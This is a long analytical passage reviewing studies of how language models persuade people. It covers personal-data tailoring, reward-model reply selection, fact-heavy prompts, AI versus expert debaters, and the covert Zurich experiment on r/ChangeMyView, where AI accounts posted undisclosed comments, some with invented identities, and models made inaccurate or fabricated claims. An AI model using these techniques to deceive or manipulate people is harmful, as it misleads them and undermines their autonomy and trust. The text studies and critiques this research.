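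The generic political messages were also harder to beat. The researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion when writing these too, whereas the generic ads for Rome and Nike came from an older model that was given no such instruction.

Matz and colleagues found weaker effects on what people would pay than on how they rated the ads. When 192 people saw four iPhone ads in a row, they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert ad for each standard deviation of extraversion. In a later, preregistered study, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. Matching still improved the ratings, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on how much people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. The researchers note that behavior is generally harder to shift than self-reports, and that they might have needed a larger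 sample. People may also enjoy an ad in their own style without wanting the product any more.

The third possible explanation is the kind of personal data used. A writer can use a trait like extraversion, for example by mentioning nightlife in an ad for Rome, but it is less obvious how to use the fact that someone is 52 and has a degree. The studies don't divide neatly into psychological and demographic ones, though. Matz and colleagues also found that political ideology alone predicted which climate speeches people preferred, with liberals favoring the ones about care and fairness, and ideology was one of the attributes Hackenburg and Margetts gave to GPT-4. None of the three teams gave a model both kinds of data for the same task, so their results can't show how much the kind of data matters.

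The effect of personalization may also depend on the subject. Matz and colleagues found that it worked for a trip to Rome but not for sneakers. They suggest that a trip has more aspects to emphasize and that people take more care over expensive purchases. A case for sanctions on China may leave less room for personalization, since its strongest argument is likely to be strong for most readers.

### Teeny and Matz's objection, and the reply

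Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded to the null result in a letter to the journal that had published it, *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. They warned against reading the experiment as conclusive evidence that AI can't improve personalized persuasion, and argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough. They also said that a null result was to be "expected" because the experiment used ten "simple sociodemographics" rather than the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) addressed these arguments one by one in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*.

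Hackenburg and Margetts had largely accepted the first point in their original paper, where they wrote that better models or different methods might well find an effect and that their result could be a lower bound. They conclude only that tailoring messages with current models isn't guaranteed to help and may need richer data and more elaborate methods than many people assumed.

They also agree that GPT-4 may have personalized too little. People who read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. However, the attributes did affect the messages on at least one topic, NATO, where right and wrong tailoring had very different results even though the instructions for both were identical. On digital privacy, GPT-4 did equally well with the wrong attributes, as one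 would expect if it had barely used them.

The main dispute is over which data to use for tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts call the objection "puzzling", because decades of political science have shown that party, race, age and gender shape people's attitudes and votes. They add that campaigns have this information, while personality scores are much harder to get. The second argument is a good one for anybody interested in what campaigns can do now. The first is weaker, because Republicans and Democrats can disagree about many things and still be moved by the same arguments. The original paper cites research in which political messages swayed different demographic groups by similar amounts. Teeny and Matz may therefore be right that a null result was predictable, but that research gives no reason to think that personality data would do better.

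In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) have since proposed a framework for sorting studies by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the tailoring and how the message reaches people. Kellogg Insight's article about this work, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), says that research commonly finds individualized messages perform better than generic ones. This overstates the evidence for static messages. In Matz's own comparison, personalized ads beat generic ones for only one of two products, and both political teams found no advantage. The article also says that AI is for now more useful for targeting people with advertisements than for personalizing messages.

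### Phone ads and donation appeals

Two more recent papers also tested tailored messages, one with advertisements and one with real money. For *LLM-Generated Ads* (December 2025), Elyas Meguellati and colleagues at the University of Queensland and the University of Zurich ran two experiments. Only the first, which they had published in shorter form in 2024, involved personalization. They had GPT-3.5 write two one-line ads for an invented phone, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, and took two human-written ads for the same traits from earlier research. Each of 400 participants rated one of the four ads on five-point scales.

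People high in openness rated the phone in GPT-3.5's openness ad at 4.14, compared with 3.71 among other participants. They were also more interested in buying it and in learning more, and all three differences were significant. The neuroticism ad did slightly worse with people high in neuroticism than with everyone else, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that anxious people avoid messages that play on their anxieties. The AI and human ads did about equally well with the people they targeted.

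This is only weak support for Matz and colleagues. The experiment had no generic ad, although its researchers write that people high in openness responded better to AI-generated messages than to generic ones. It compared different people reading the same ad, and people who like novelty may give higher ratings to any new phone. Matz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their preregistered study, where extraverts were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever ad they had seen.

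The second experiment used much newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4) and complete ads with pictures. The ads used general persuasive techniques and no information about the reader. When 800 people chose between an AI ad and a human one, 59.1% preferred the AI's. The lead was largest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and disappeared for claims of scarcity (51.5%), which people seem to distrust whoever writes them. This fits Hackenburg and Margetts's suggestion that these models' persuasive power lies in their generic messages. However, the experiment can't show whether personal data would have helped, because nobody saw a personalized ad.

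The donation study has a much better design for this question. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared personalized, generic and falsely personalized appeals, with a human-written and a GPT-4.5 version of each. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Falsely personalized posts were written for roughly the opposite profile, so an older, religious, conservative man would get one meant for a young, nonreligious, liberal woman. Each person saw six short social media posts on one page, one of each kind, for six real cancer charities. Participants rated each post's persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

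In the first study, with 658 participants, the average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. Personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. When the researchers reanalyzed the donations as shares of each person's total donation, the overall effect of personalization was no longer significant, though only narrowly (P = 0.07).

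In the second study, with 642 participants, personalization did help. Personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalized posts 11.0%. The gain over generic posts was significant (P = 0.01) but came to about a quarter of a cent per post. The first study seems to support Hackenburg and Margetts and the second Teeny and Matz, although the second used the kind of broad demographic data that Teeny and Matz consider least useful.

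But the 13.7% combines AI and human posts. The AI posts were reused from the first study, but the human writers were new. In the first study, they were 16 people with academic training in behavioral science, writing for all kinds of readers. In the second, they were 164 ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Caffier and colleagues think personalization did better the second time because of this closer fit between writers and readers. If they are right, the gain is little evidence of how much personal data helps an AI persuade. The benefit of personalization did not differ significantly between AI and human posts, so we can't tell from these data whether their explanation is correct.

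In the second study, by contrast, the AI posts' ratings averaged 4.94 for generic posts, 4.93 for personalized ones and 4.55 for falsely personalized ones. The 0.38-point gap between the last two came entirely from a penalty for getting the reader wrong, but without the generic posts for comparison it would have looked like a benefit of personalization. People also gave more money in response to personalized posts without rating them as significantly more persuasive, which is some evidence against the idea that ratings exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

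Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they doubt that their data is accurate. But most mistaken guesses about a reader would be less thoroughly wrong than the false profiles in this experiment, and would probably do less harm.

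## Personal data compared with other sources of persuasive power

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much personal data adds to a conversation's persuasive effect. It also reports the effects of a model's size, training and instructions. Personal data increased persuasion by a bit less than half a point on a 100-point scale, while telling the model to use more facts increased it by about five times as much. Kobi Hackenburg had earlier found no average gain from tailoring static messages.

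### The Levers study

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three preregistered online experiments with adults in the UK. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, and the reported total of 76,977 participants is higher because it includes people once for each experiment they joined. Participants discussed 707 political positions with 19 models, from small open ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

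Each participant rated a position on three scales from 0 to 100 and wrote down the reasons for their view. They then chatted with a model for two to ten turns, usually about nine minutes, and rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured each effect as the difference from that group in percentage points. The consent form mentioned that participants might talk to an AI, but the model was instructed not to say that it was trying to persuade them.

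Conversation was much more persuasive than a static message. A 200-word text by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a chat with the same model shifted it by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the chats' effect remained.

### Three ways of using personal data

In the first experiment, the researchers added the person's initial rating and written reasons to the prompt for a random half of the conversations. In the other two, the personal data also included age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial view and how important the person considered the issue.

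The researchers also used personal data in supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples that it should imitate. They fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, around half of which included personal data.

Their most sophisticated method was a reward model, a second model that scores replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuaded a person would end up, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chat model drafted at least 12 replies, and the person saw the highest-scoring one. In the personalized version, the reward model also had the person's profile, so it could pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

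Across all methods and experiments, personal data added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. The eleven separate estimates in the supplement to Hackenburg and colleagues' article range from -0.20 to 0.94 points, and four are significant.

No method was clearly the best. For open models, personal data added 0.89 points with the reward model and almost nothing with fine-tuning alone. But in the third experiment, which used only commercial models, personal data added 0.35 points with the reward model and 0.77 points without it.

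This result is consistent with the earlier null result. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment on static messages could not rule out a gain of up to about 0.8 points, so it could easily have missed one of 0.43. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues described their ranking of the sources of persuasion as "contrary to popular concerns". In the *Science* version, they reported the same estimate but dropped that phrase and added that personalization "does indeed make AI persuasion more effective" and that even small effects can matter at scale.

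### What else made the models more persuasive

| Change | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
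| Prompt telling the model to use information | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |

The reward model made the biggest difference to the smallest model in the second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). It raised that model's persuasive effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, the 51% increase reported in the article's abstract, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers' own training can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were probably the same size and nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed.

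Personal data came well behind the other methods for open models, but the gap was much smaller for commercial ones. There the reward model added only 0.63 points, and its interval overlaps with the one for personal data. The researchers also found no reliable gain from more computing power among commercial models. Of the changes in the table, training a model with ten times the computing power is beyond almost everyone, while adding a profile takes a few lines in a prompt for anyone who has the data.

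Prompting is nearly free and needs no data. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts, the simplest of which was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful was an instruction to lead with evidence and facts the person was unlikely to know, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts to tell stories or point to what other people think did no better than the simplest one.

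Two strategies did significantly worse than the simple prompt, and they were the two that relied most on getting to know the person. "Moral reframing", in which the model had to find out the person's moral values and connect the issue to them, did 0.8 points worse. "Deep canvassing", in which it had to draw out the person's views before arguing, did 1.5 points worse.

### Facts, and how many of them were true

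Hackenburg and colleagues think that information explains much of this pattern. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between the versions they tested, and 75% for commercial models.

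The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and the prompts also differed in other ways. The link between more claims and greater persuasion also has exceptions. In the third experiment, models that stressed what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 under the simple prompt, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. The content of the claims evidently matters too.

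*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on four newer models, which argued about the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Across 12,988 participants, it was no more persuasive overall than a plain prompt. The share of people who ended up on the model's side was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points higher with the information prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but 4.4 points lower for GPT-4.1. So a prompt that works for one model may not work for another, even one from the same company.

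The information prompt also reduced accuracy. In the Levers study, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. By that fairly generous standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the other prompts. That version also made far more inaccurate claims than its predecessor, and the reward model slightly lowered the accuracy of open models.

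Falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason those claims persuade. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up evidence wherever that would help than when they gave it the ordinary information prompt. This is a better test of lying than the one by Timm and colleagues, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it provides little evidence about how persuasive more extensive lying could be.

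The researchers also estimated what happens when a persuader combines the best options for model, training, prompt and personal data. The 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. Personal data was one of the options, but if its effect here was close to its average effect, it contributed little to the difference.

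### AI against expert persuaders

If information is what counts, a model should have a large advantage over people, who can't type nearly as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team that again included Tappin, tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Their paper, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, has since been retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The studies that Hölbling and colleagues had pooled, which showed no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, mostly used older models, and their human persuaders weren't champions.

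In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all had an information prompt. None of the comparisons involved personal data. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
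|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The table's figure for the AI's lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within those debaters' own experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

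The researchers then limited the AI to about the same speed and message length as the debaters. It normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and felt that they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that drop was only about half as large.

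The limit reduced speed, length and the number of claims together, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims matters. But the number of claims also predicted which groups of humans were more persuasive, and did so better than the number of words or the number of accurate claims. Participants were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with their feeling that the other party had made things up.

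The fourth experiment measured behavior by recording how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for years tried to persuade them to give. Compared with the control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. This is an impressive result, though canvassers usually work face to face rather than by typing, and £1 is a small amount to give away.

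Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI were also no longer significantly more generous than those who had talked to a canvasser.

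### Why profiles add so little in conversation

One explanation is that people's own words already reveal what matters. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogues, includes examples of models using such cues. In one, a person mentions being a "lab tech", and the model infers a scientific mindset and argues accordingly. In another, someone complains that protests block traffic, and the model switches from abstract principles to practical effects. These are hand-picked successes, so they show that models can use such cues but don't measure how much more persuasive the cues make them.

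The Levers study is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it directly. It gave models the person's own reasons before the conversation, and that added little, as one would expect if people would have revealed those reasons anyway. But people don't reveal much in these chats. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the typical participant typed 68 words per conversation. The explanation also can't account for Hackenburg and Margetts's null result, since nobody could reply to their static messages. A proper test would give the same model the same profiles for both static messages and conversations, and compare how much the profiles helped in each.

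Deep canvassing and moral reframing performed poorly, which suggests that learning more about a person does little to persuade them. It could also mean that learning about them takes up time that could be spent on factual claims. Both strategies produced very few such claims, a problem Timm and colleagues also noticed in their personalized debates.

Hackenburg and colleagues prefer the explanation that people respond to the same arguments in similar ways, which Hackenburg and Margetts had also suggested. Personalization can only work if different messages persuade different people, and Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect as support for theories in which such differences are small.

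This is plausible, but a small effect could also mean that people do differ and the models fail to exploit the differences. Tappin's own experiment with video advertisements gives some support to that explanation, because targeting by a single attribute worked well there. His team knew from earlier tests which advertisement worked for whom, whereas a model with a profile in its prompt has to predict this without such tests.

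The Levers study came closest to removing the guesswork with its personalized reward model, which had learned from the results of tens of thousands of real conversations. Personal data still added less than a point. That is the best evidence for the view that people are similar, but the reward model could only choose between replies that the chat model had written from one prompt. If stories work best on one person and statistics on another, it could not switch between them.

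Demographic labels may be bad at predicting objections, since a 60-year-old Conservative with a degree could object to a policy for dozens of reasons. But this can't fully explain why personalization helps so little, because in the first Levers experiment the models had the person's actual reasons and no demographics, and the benefit was still small. Labels did make a difference in the donation study by Caffier and colleagues, where appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse, perhaps because readers sensed that the appeals were meant for somebody else. That is a reason to get the labels right if one uses them, but it isn't evidence that they help a model find better arguments.

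The tested profiles may also have contained too little information. The first experiment used only an opinion and the reasons for it, while the other two added nine more facts. A rough comparison that weights the published estimates by their precision gives a gain of about 0.36 points for the short profile and 0.49 for the long one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the extra facts probably added at most half a point. The experiments also used different models and methods, which makes the comparison less reliable.

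None of the profiles included personality, browsing history or previous conversations, and none of the models had weeks to learn about someone, as in the covert experiment described later. The Levers data therefore provide little evidence about an assistant that has talked to a person every day for a year. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that how researchers use the information may matter too. Many experiments keep the same persuasive goal and only adapt its presentation to the reader's background, which may make little use of even a rich profile.

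Discussing the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that making many claims may work because it raises the chance that one of them is the argument a person is most receptive to. If so, predicting which one will work should matter less when a model makes 37 claims, and personal data should help more when the model has to be brief, as in a text message or a short comment. Nobody has tested this by giving profiles to a model limited to human speed and length.

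## The r/ChangeMyView experiment: method and results

A forum commenter usually has one chance to convince a reader, so knowing something about that reader might matter more there than in a long chat. The University of Zurich experiment offers a test of this. Its AI accounts wrote single comments on r/ChangeMyView, using a profile of the person they were answering for some comments but not others. Those people were on the forum for their own reasons and did not know they were in a study.

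The researchers, who asked to stay anonymous, described their methods and results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy the site downloaded before public access to the original ended. The team later decided not to publish the full study, so the abstract is the only first-hand account of most of the results.

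### The forum and its deltas

A user opens a discussion on r/ChangeMyView by stating a view and the reasons for it, in at least 500 characters. The original poster (OP) must start answering challengers within three hours. Comments must challenge some part of the view or ask a clarifying question, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019), and moderators ban people who keep breaking the rules. The forum also prohibits undisclosed use of AI.

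When a comment changes someone's view, that person is supposed to reply with a delta symbol (∆) and explain what changed. Anyone, not just the original poster, can award a delta. An automated account called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a public leaderboard.

An OP can award a delta without switching sides. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) distinguish OPs who abandon their view from those who revise it and those who only concede that a comment made a good point. In an example of revision from the Zurich abstract, an OP who wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages gave a delta to someone who suggested paying all teachers more.

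Many discussions lead to a delta, but most comments don't earn one, even when the OP is open to persuasion. In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 40,000 posts on social and political subjects, about 47% of which had led to a delta. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), a study of the forum's early years, found that a typical discussion had 54 replies and that OPs who gave any deltas gave only 1.5 on average.

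### How the accounts produced a comment

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, first searched the web and discarded any post that required knowledge of events after December 2023 to answer, because the models' training data didn't reliably extend beyond that date. This must have kept the accounts out of many arguments about current events.

The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. It first sorted posts by topic and by reading difficulty, and randomized within those groups so that each condition would get a similar mix. (This is called stratified randomization.) The conditions were:

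- **Generic:** the models had only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalization:** the models also had the OP's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another LLM from the OP's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community Aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the comment after fine-tuning on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

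For each post, the software generated 16 draft replies. In the Generic and Personalization conditions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the drafts. An LLM judge then compared the drafts in pairs over four knockout rounds, with the winner of each pair advancing.

The winning draft was posted after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, centered on about 15 minutes. A team member reviewed every comment, but the review could happen shortly after publication, according to the pre-analysis plan quoted in political scientist Kevin Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*. If the reviewer found a comment ethically problematic, or if the comment mentioned that an AI had written it, the team would delete it and drop the post from the study.

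The accounts rarely commented more than once in a discussion. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which were spread over 1,515 discussions. The experiment therefore mostly tested static messages, even though it took place in a discussion forum. The median comment was 226 words long, about the same length as the messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's study.

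Even in the Generic condition, every model was given at least several hundred characters of the OP's own reasoning, which is much the same information that the first Levers experiment counted as personal data. The r/ChangeMyView experiment therefore tests what five guessed facts add to a detailed statement of someone's opinion. It can't show how much the statement itself contributed, because every model had it.

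### The persuasive rates

Over four months, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded 583 posts that were later deleted, which left 478. Their main measure was the persuasive rate, the share of comments that received a delta.

| | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
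| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The human baseline covers direct replies to the OP because the forum's rules require those to challenge the OP's view, while replies further down may agree with it. For the percentiles, the researchers calculated a persuasive rate for each user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. They counted users as experts if they had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. A percentile of 98.2 means the condition's average rate was higher than the rates of 98.2% of experts.

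The researchers do not give the number of posts in each condition, but only a few splits would produce exactly the published rates. One is groups of 161, 161 and 156 posts, with 29, 27 and 14 deltas. The others also imply about 70 deltas in total. These are small numbers for a study that commented on more than a thousand posts.

The abstract also reports that forum users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. But the forum's rules discourage users from accusing each other of being fake, so their silence is weaker evidence of successful disguise than it seems. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop users from discussing the AI accounts. Reddit itself noticed many of the accounts. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the company removed 21 of the 34, but that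 the order of events is unclear.

### Personalization barely differed from generic

In a subheading, The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* described personalized AI as having the highest persuasive power. That is true, but the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is probably only two or three deltas, so the order could have reversed if a couple of OPs had decided differently.

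The abstract contains no test of this difference, but the published rates are enough for a rough one. Suppose that the three conditions were equal in size, with about 159 posts each. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is then

√[(0.180 × 0.820 + 0.168 × 0.832) / 159] ≈ 0.043

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 1.2-point personalization effect runs from roughly −7 to +10 points.

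To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as 1.2 points, the researchers would have needed

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.180 × 0.820 + 0.168 × 0.832) / 0.012² ≈ 15,600

posts in each condition. At the rate at which they collected usable posts, filling just these two conditions would have taken more than twenty years. With the posts they had, they could reliably detect only a gain of about 13 points, meaning a persuasive rate of around 30% with personalization.

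The experiment did not show whether personalization works on Reddit, but it does make a very large effect unlikely. Doubling the generic rate would have meant a gain of 16.8 points, well outside the interval, but a 50% increase, or 8.4 points, is inside it. The estimated increase in odds is 9%, with an interval from about −39% to +94%. That interval includes the 48.7% increase that Salvi and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in their corrected comparison, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

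If the true effect was small, the design may explain why. The OP's post already contained the view and the arguments behind it. The profile was a guess, and the abstract has no information on how often the guesses were right. The tournament may also have worked against personalization. The researchers mention the profile only in connection with writing the drafts, and if the judge didn't have it, the judge may have favored drafts that would appeal to anybody.

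The fine-tuned model's poor performance is a clearer result. It did 7.8 points worse than the Generic condition, and under the same assumptions the interval for that gap runs from about 0.5 to 15 points. But fine-tuning wasn't the only difference. GPT-4o wrote all the Community Aligned drafts, while the other two conditions could also use Claude and Llama. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) objected that using several models made the findings hard to interpret. They were right about this comparison, but the objection has less force when comparing Personalization with Generic, since both used the same three models.

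Fine-tuning on successful examples did little to improve persuasion in the Levers study either. A comment that earned a delta from one OP may not contain much that a model can reuse with other posters and posts.

### Were the models really six times as persuasive as humans?

The researchers report persuasive rates three to six times higher than the human baseline. This is roughly right, since dividing the rates by the baseline of 2.7% gives 3.3 for Community Aligned, 6.2 for Generic and 6.7 for Personalization. Given the intervals, the true ratios could range from about 2 to 9. These ratios don't necessarily show that the models were better at persuading people, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions but not to human commenters.

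Munger's main statistical objection is that the researchers excluded deleted posts. He calls this "classic post-treatment bias" because the deletions happened after the AI had commented. If OPs who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, or if moderators removed posts whose authors had stopped responding, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The exclusions removed more than half of the sample, and Munger thinks the bias could account for the entire effect.

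Leaving out deleted posts could explain at most about two thirds of the AI accounts' lead over humans. The published rates imply about 70 deltas. If none of the 583 discarded posts produced a delta, the AI accounts would have earned those 70 from 1,061 comments, a rate of 6.6%, which is about 2.4 times the human baseline. The researchers don't specify whether they also left deleted posts out of the human baseline. If they did, the same bias would have raised the human figure too, and less of the lead would need explaining.

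Deletions are less of a problem for comparing the AI conditions with each other, because random assignment should have given each condition a similar share of posts that were going to be deleted anyway. They could still bias the comparison if one kind of comment made deletion more likely than another, and the abstract doesn't report deletions by condition. Personalization and Generic differ by only two or three deltas, so even a slight imbalance could matter.

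Speed may also have helped the accounts, which replied soon after a post appeared, while the baseline includes people who commented hours later. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The pattern also held among people commenting on the forum for the first time, so experienced users arriving early doesn't fully explain it. The Zurich researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for the time between post and comment, and were consistent across topics and levels of readability. They give no figures for these checks, but a threefold advantage would not explain a sixfold difference.

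The baseline is also an average of everyone's direct replies, including hasty ones. The AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts, at a length Munger thinks few human users would bother to write. He objects that the study doesn't control for effort, which seems to me the fairest criticism of the sixfold figure.

The comparison is reasonable for judging what a campaign could achieve, since someone running one can generate 16 drafts for almost nothing. But it is unfair to the person as a measure of how well a model argues compared with someone trying equally hard.

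The percentiles partly address this, because people with at least 30 deltas presumably put in some effort. Munger dismisses the 99th percentile claim as "completely meaningless", which seems too harsh when even the Generic condition did better than 96.5% of the experts. But the researchers oversold the result. They wrote of "surpassing all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness", although by their own figures nearly 2% of experts had a higher rate than their best condition. They also described the result as approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risks from AI, but collecting deltas on one forum is a much narrower skill than that suggests.

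Munger also complains that the study doesn't control for truth. Many of the comments relied on invented biographies, which an honest human can't use, and Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to an identity in 43% of the archived comments. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from lying about who was speaking. The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the Personalization condition, but outsiders can't check because the archive doesn't label comments by condition. If the Generic comments used invented identities just as often, the lies would have raised the success rates of both conditions without changing the difference between them.

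Alpert and Adams suggest that, given how much AI-generated content Reddit now hosts, some of the OPs may not have been human and the models may have been persuading other models. Nobody knows how many OPs were automated. Their presence would affect the three AI conditions about equally, and human commenters were answering the same kinds of posts. It would therefore inflate the AI's lead only if automated OPs were especially receptive to AI-written text, which is possible but not supported by any evidence here.

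At least one of the researchers' choices favored the humans, because they credited a human comment with a delta if anyone awarded one in the thread below it, even though someone else might have written the comment that earned it. Overall, the AI comments probably did better than typical human ones, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. A fairer test would have randomly assigned posts to an AI or a skilled human, with the same time limit and the same freedom to discard drafts.

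### What a delta measures

Deltas have an advantage over the ratings in most survey experiments because people give them unprompted, in public, with an explanation, and for arguments about views they chose to post.

But a delta is a crude measure. Freeborn and colleagues call it idiosyncratic and point out that it almost certainly misses smaller shifts of opinion. It also can't record a shift away from the commenter's position, so a comment that annoys an OP into holding the original view more firmly counts the same as one nobody read. An experiment that counted only deltas would have missed participants' shift away from their human opponents' positions in Salvi and colleagues' debates.

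OPs may also give deltas as much for a commenter's friendliness and patience as for the argument. Freeborn and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in comments from an older collection of r/ChangeMyView discussions. Conceding points and showing empathy predicted a delta. Challenging the OP's assumptions predicted the lack of one, and appealing to logic and evidence did so more weakly. These are correlations, and concessions may be more common in discussions that are already going well.

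The Zurich researchers did not follow up with the OPs, so nobody knows how long any change of mind lasted. Petruzzellis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that deltas can reflect real changes of mind. They compared the other political and social forums that people used in the year before and the year after posting on r/ChangeMyView. People who had given a delta were more likely to join or leave certain forums; for example, they were roughly 20% more likely to leave one for supporters of Donald Trump. This doesn't show that the comment that earned the delta caused the change, since people already drifting away from a community may be readier to give deltas.

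### 137 deltas on 1,783 comments

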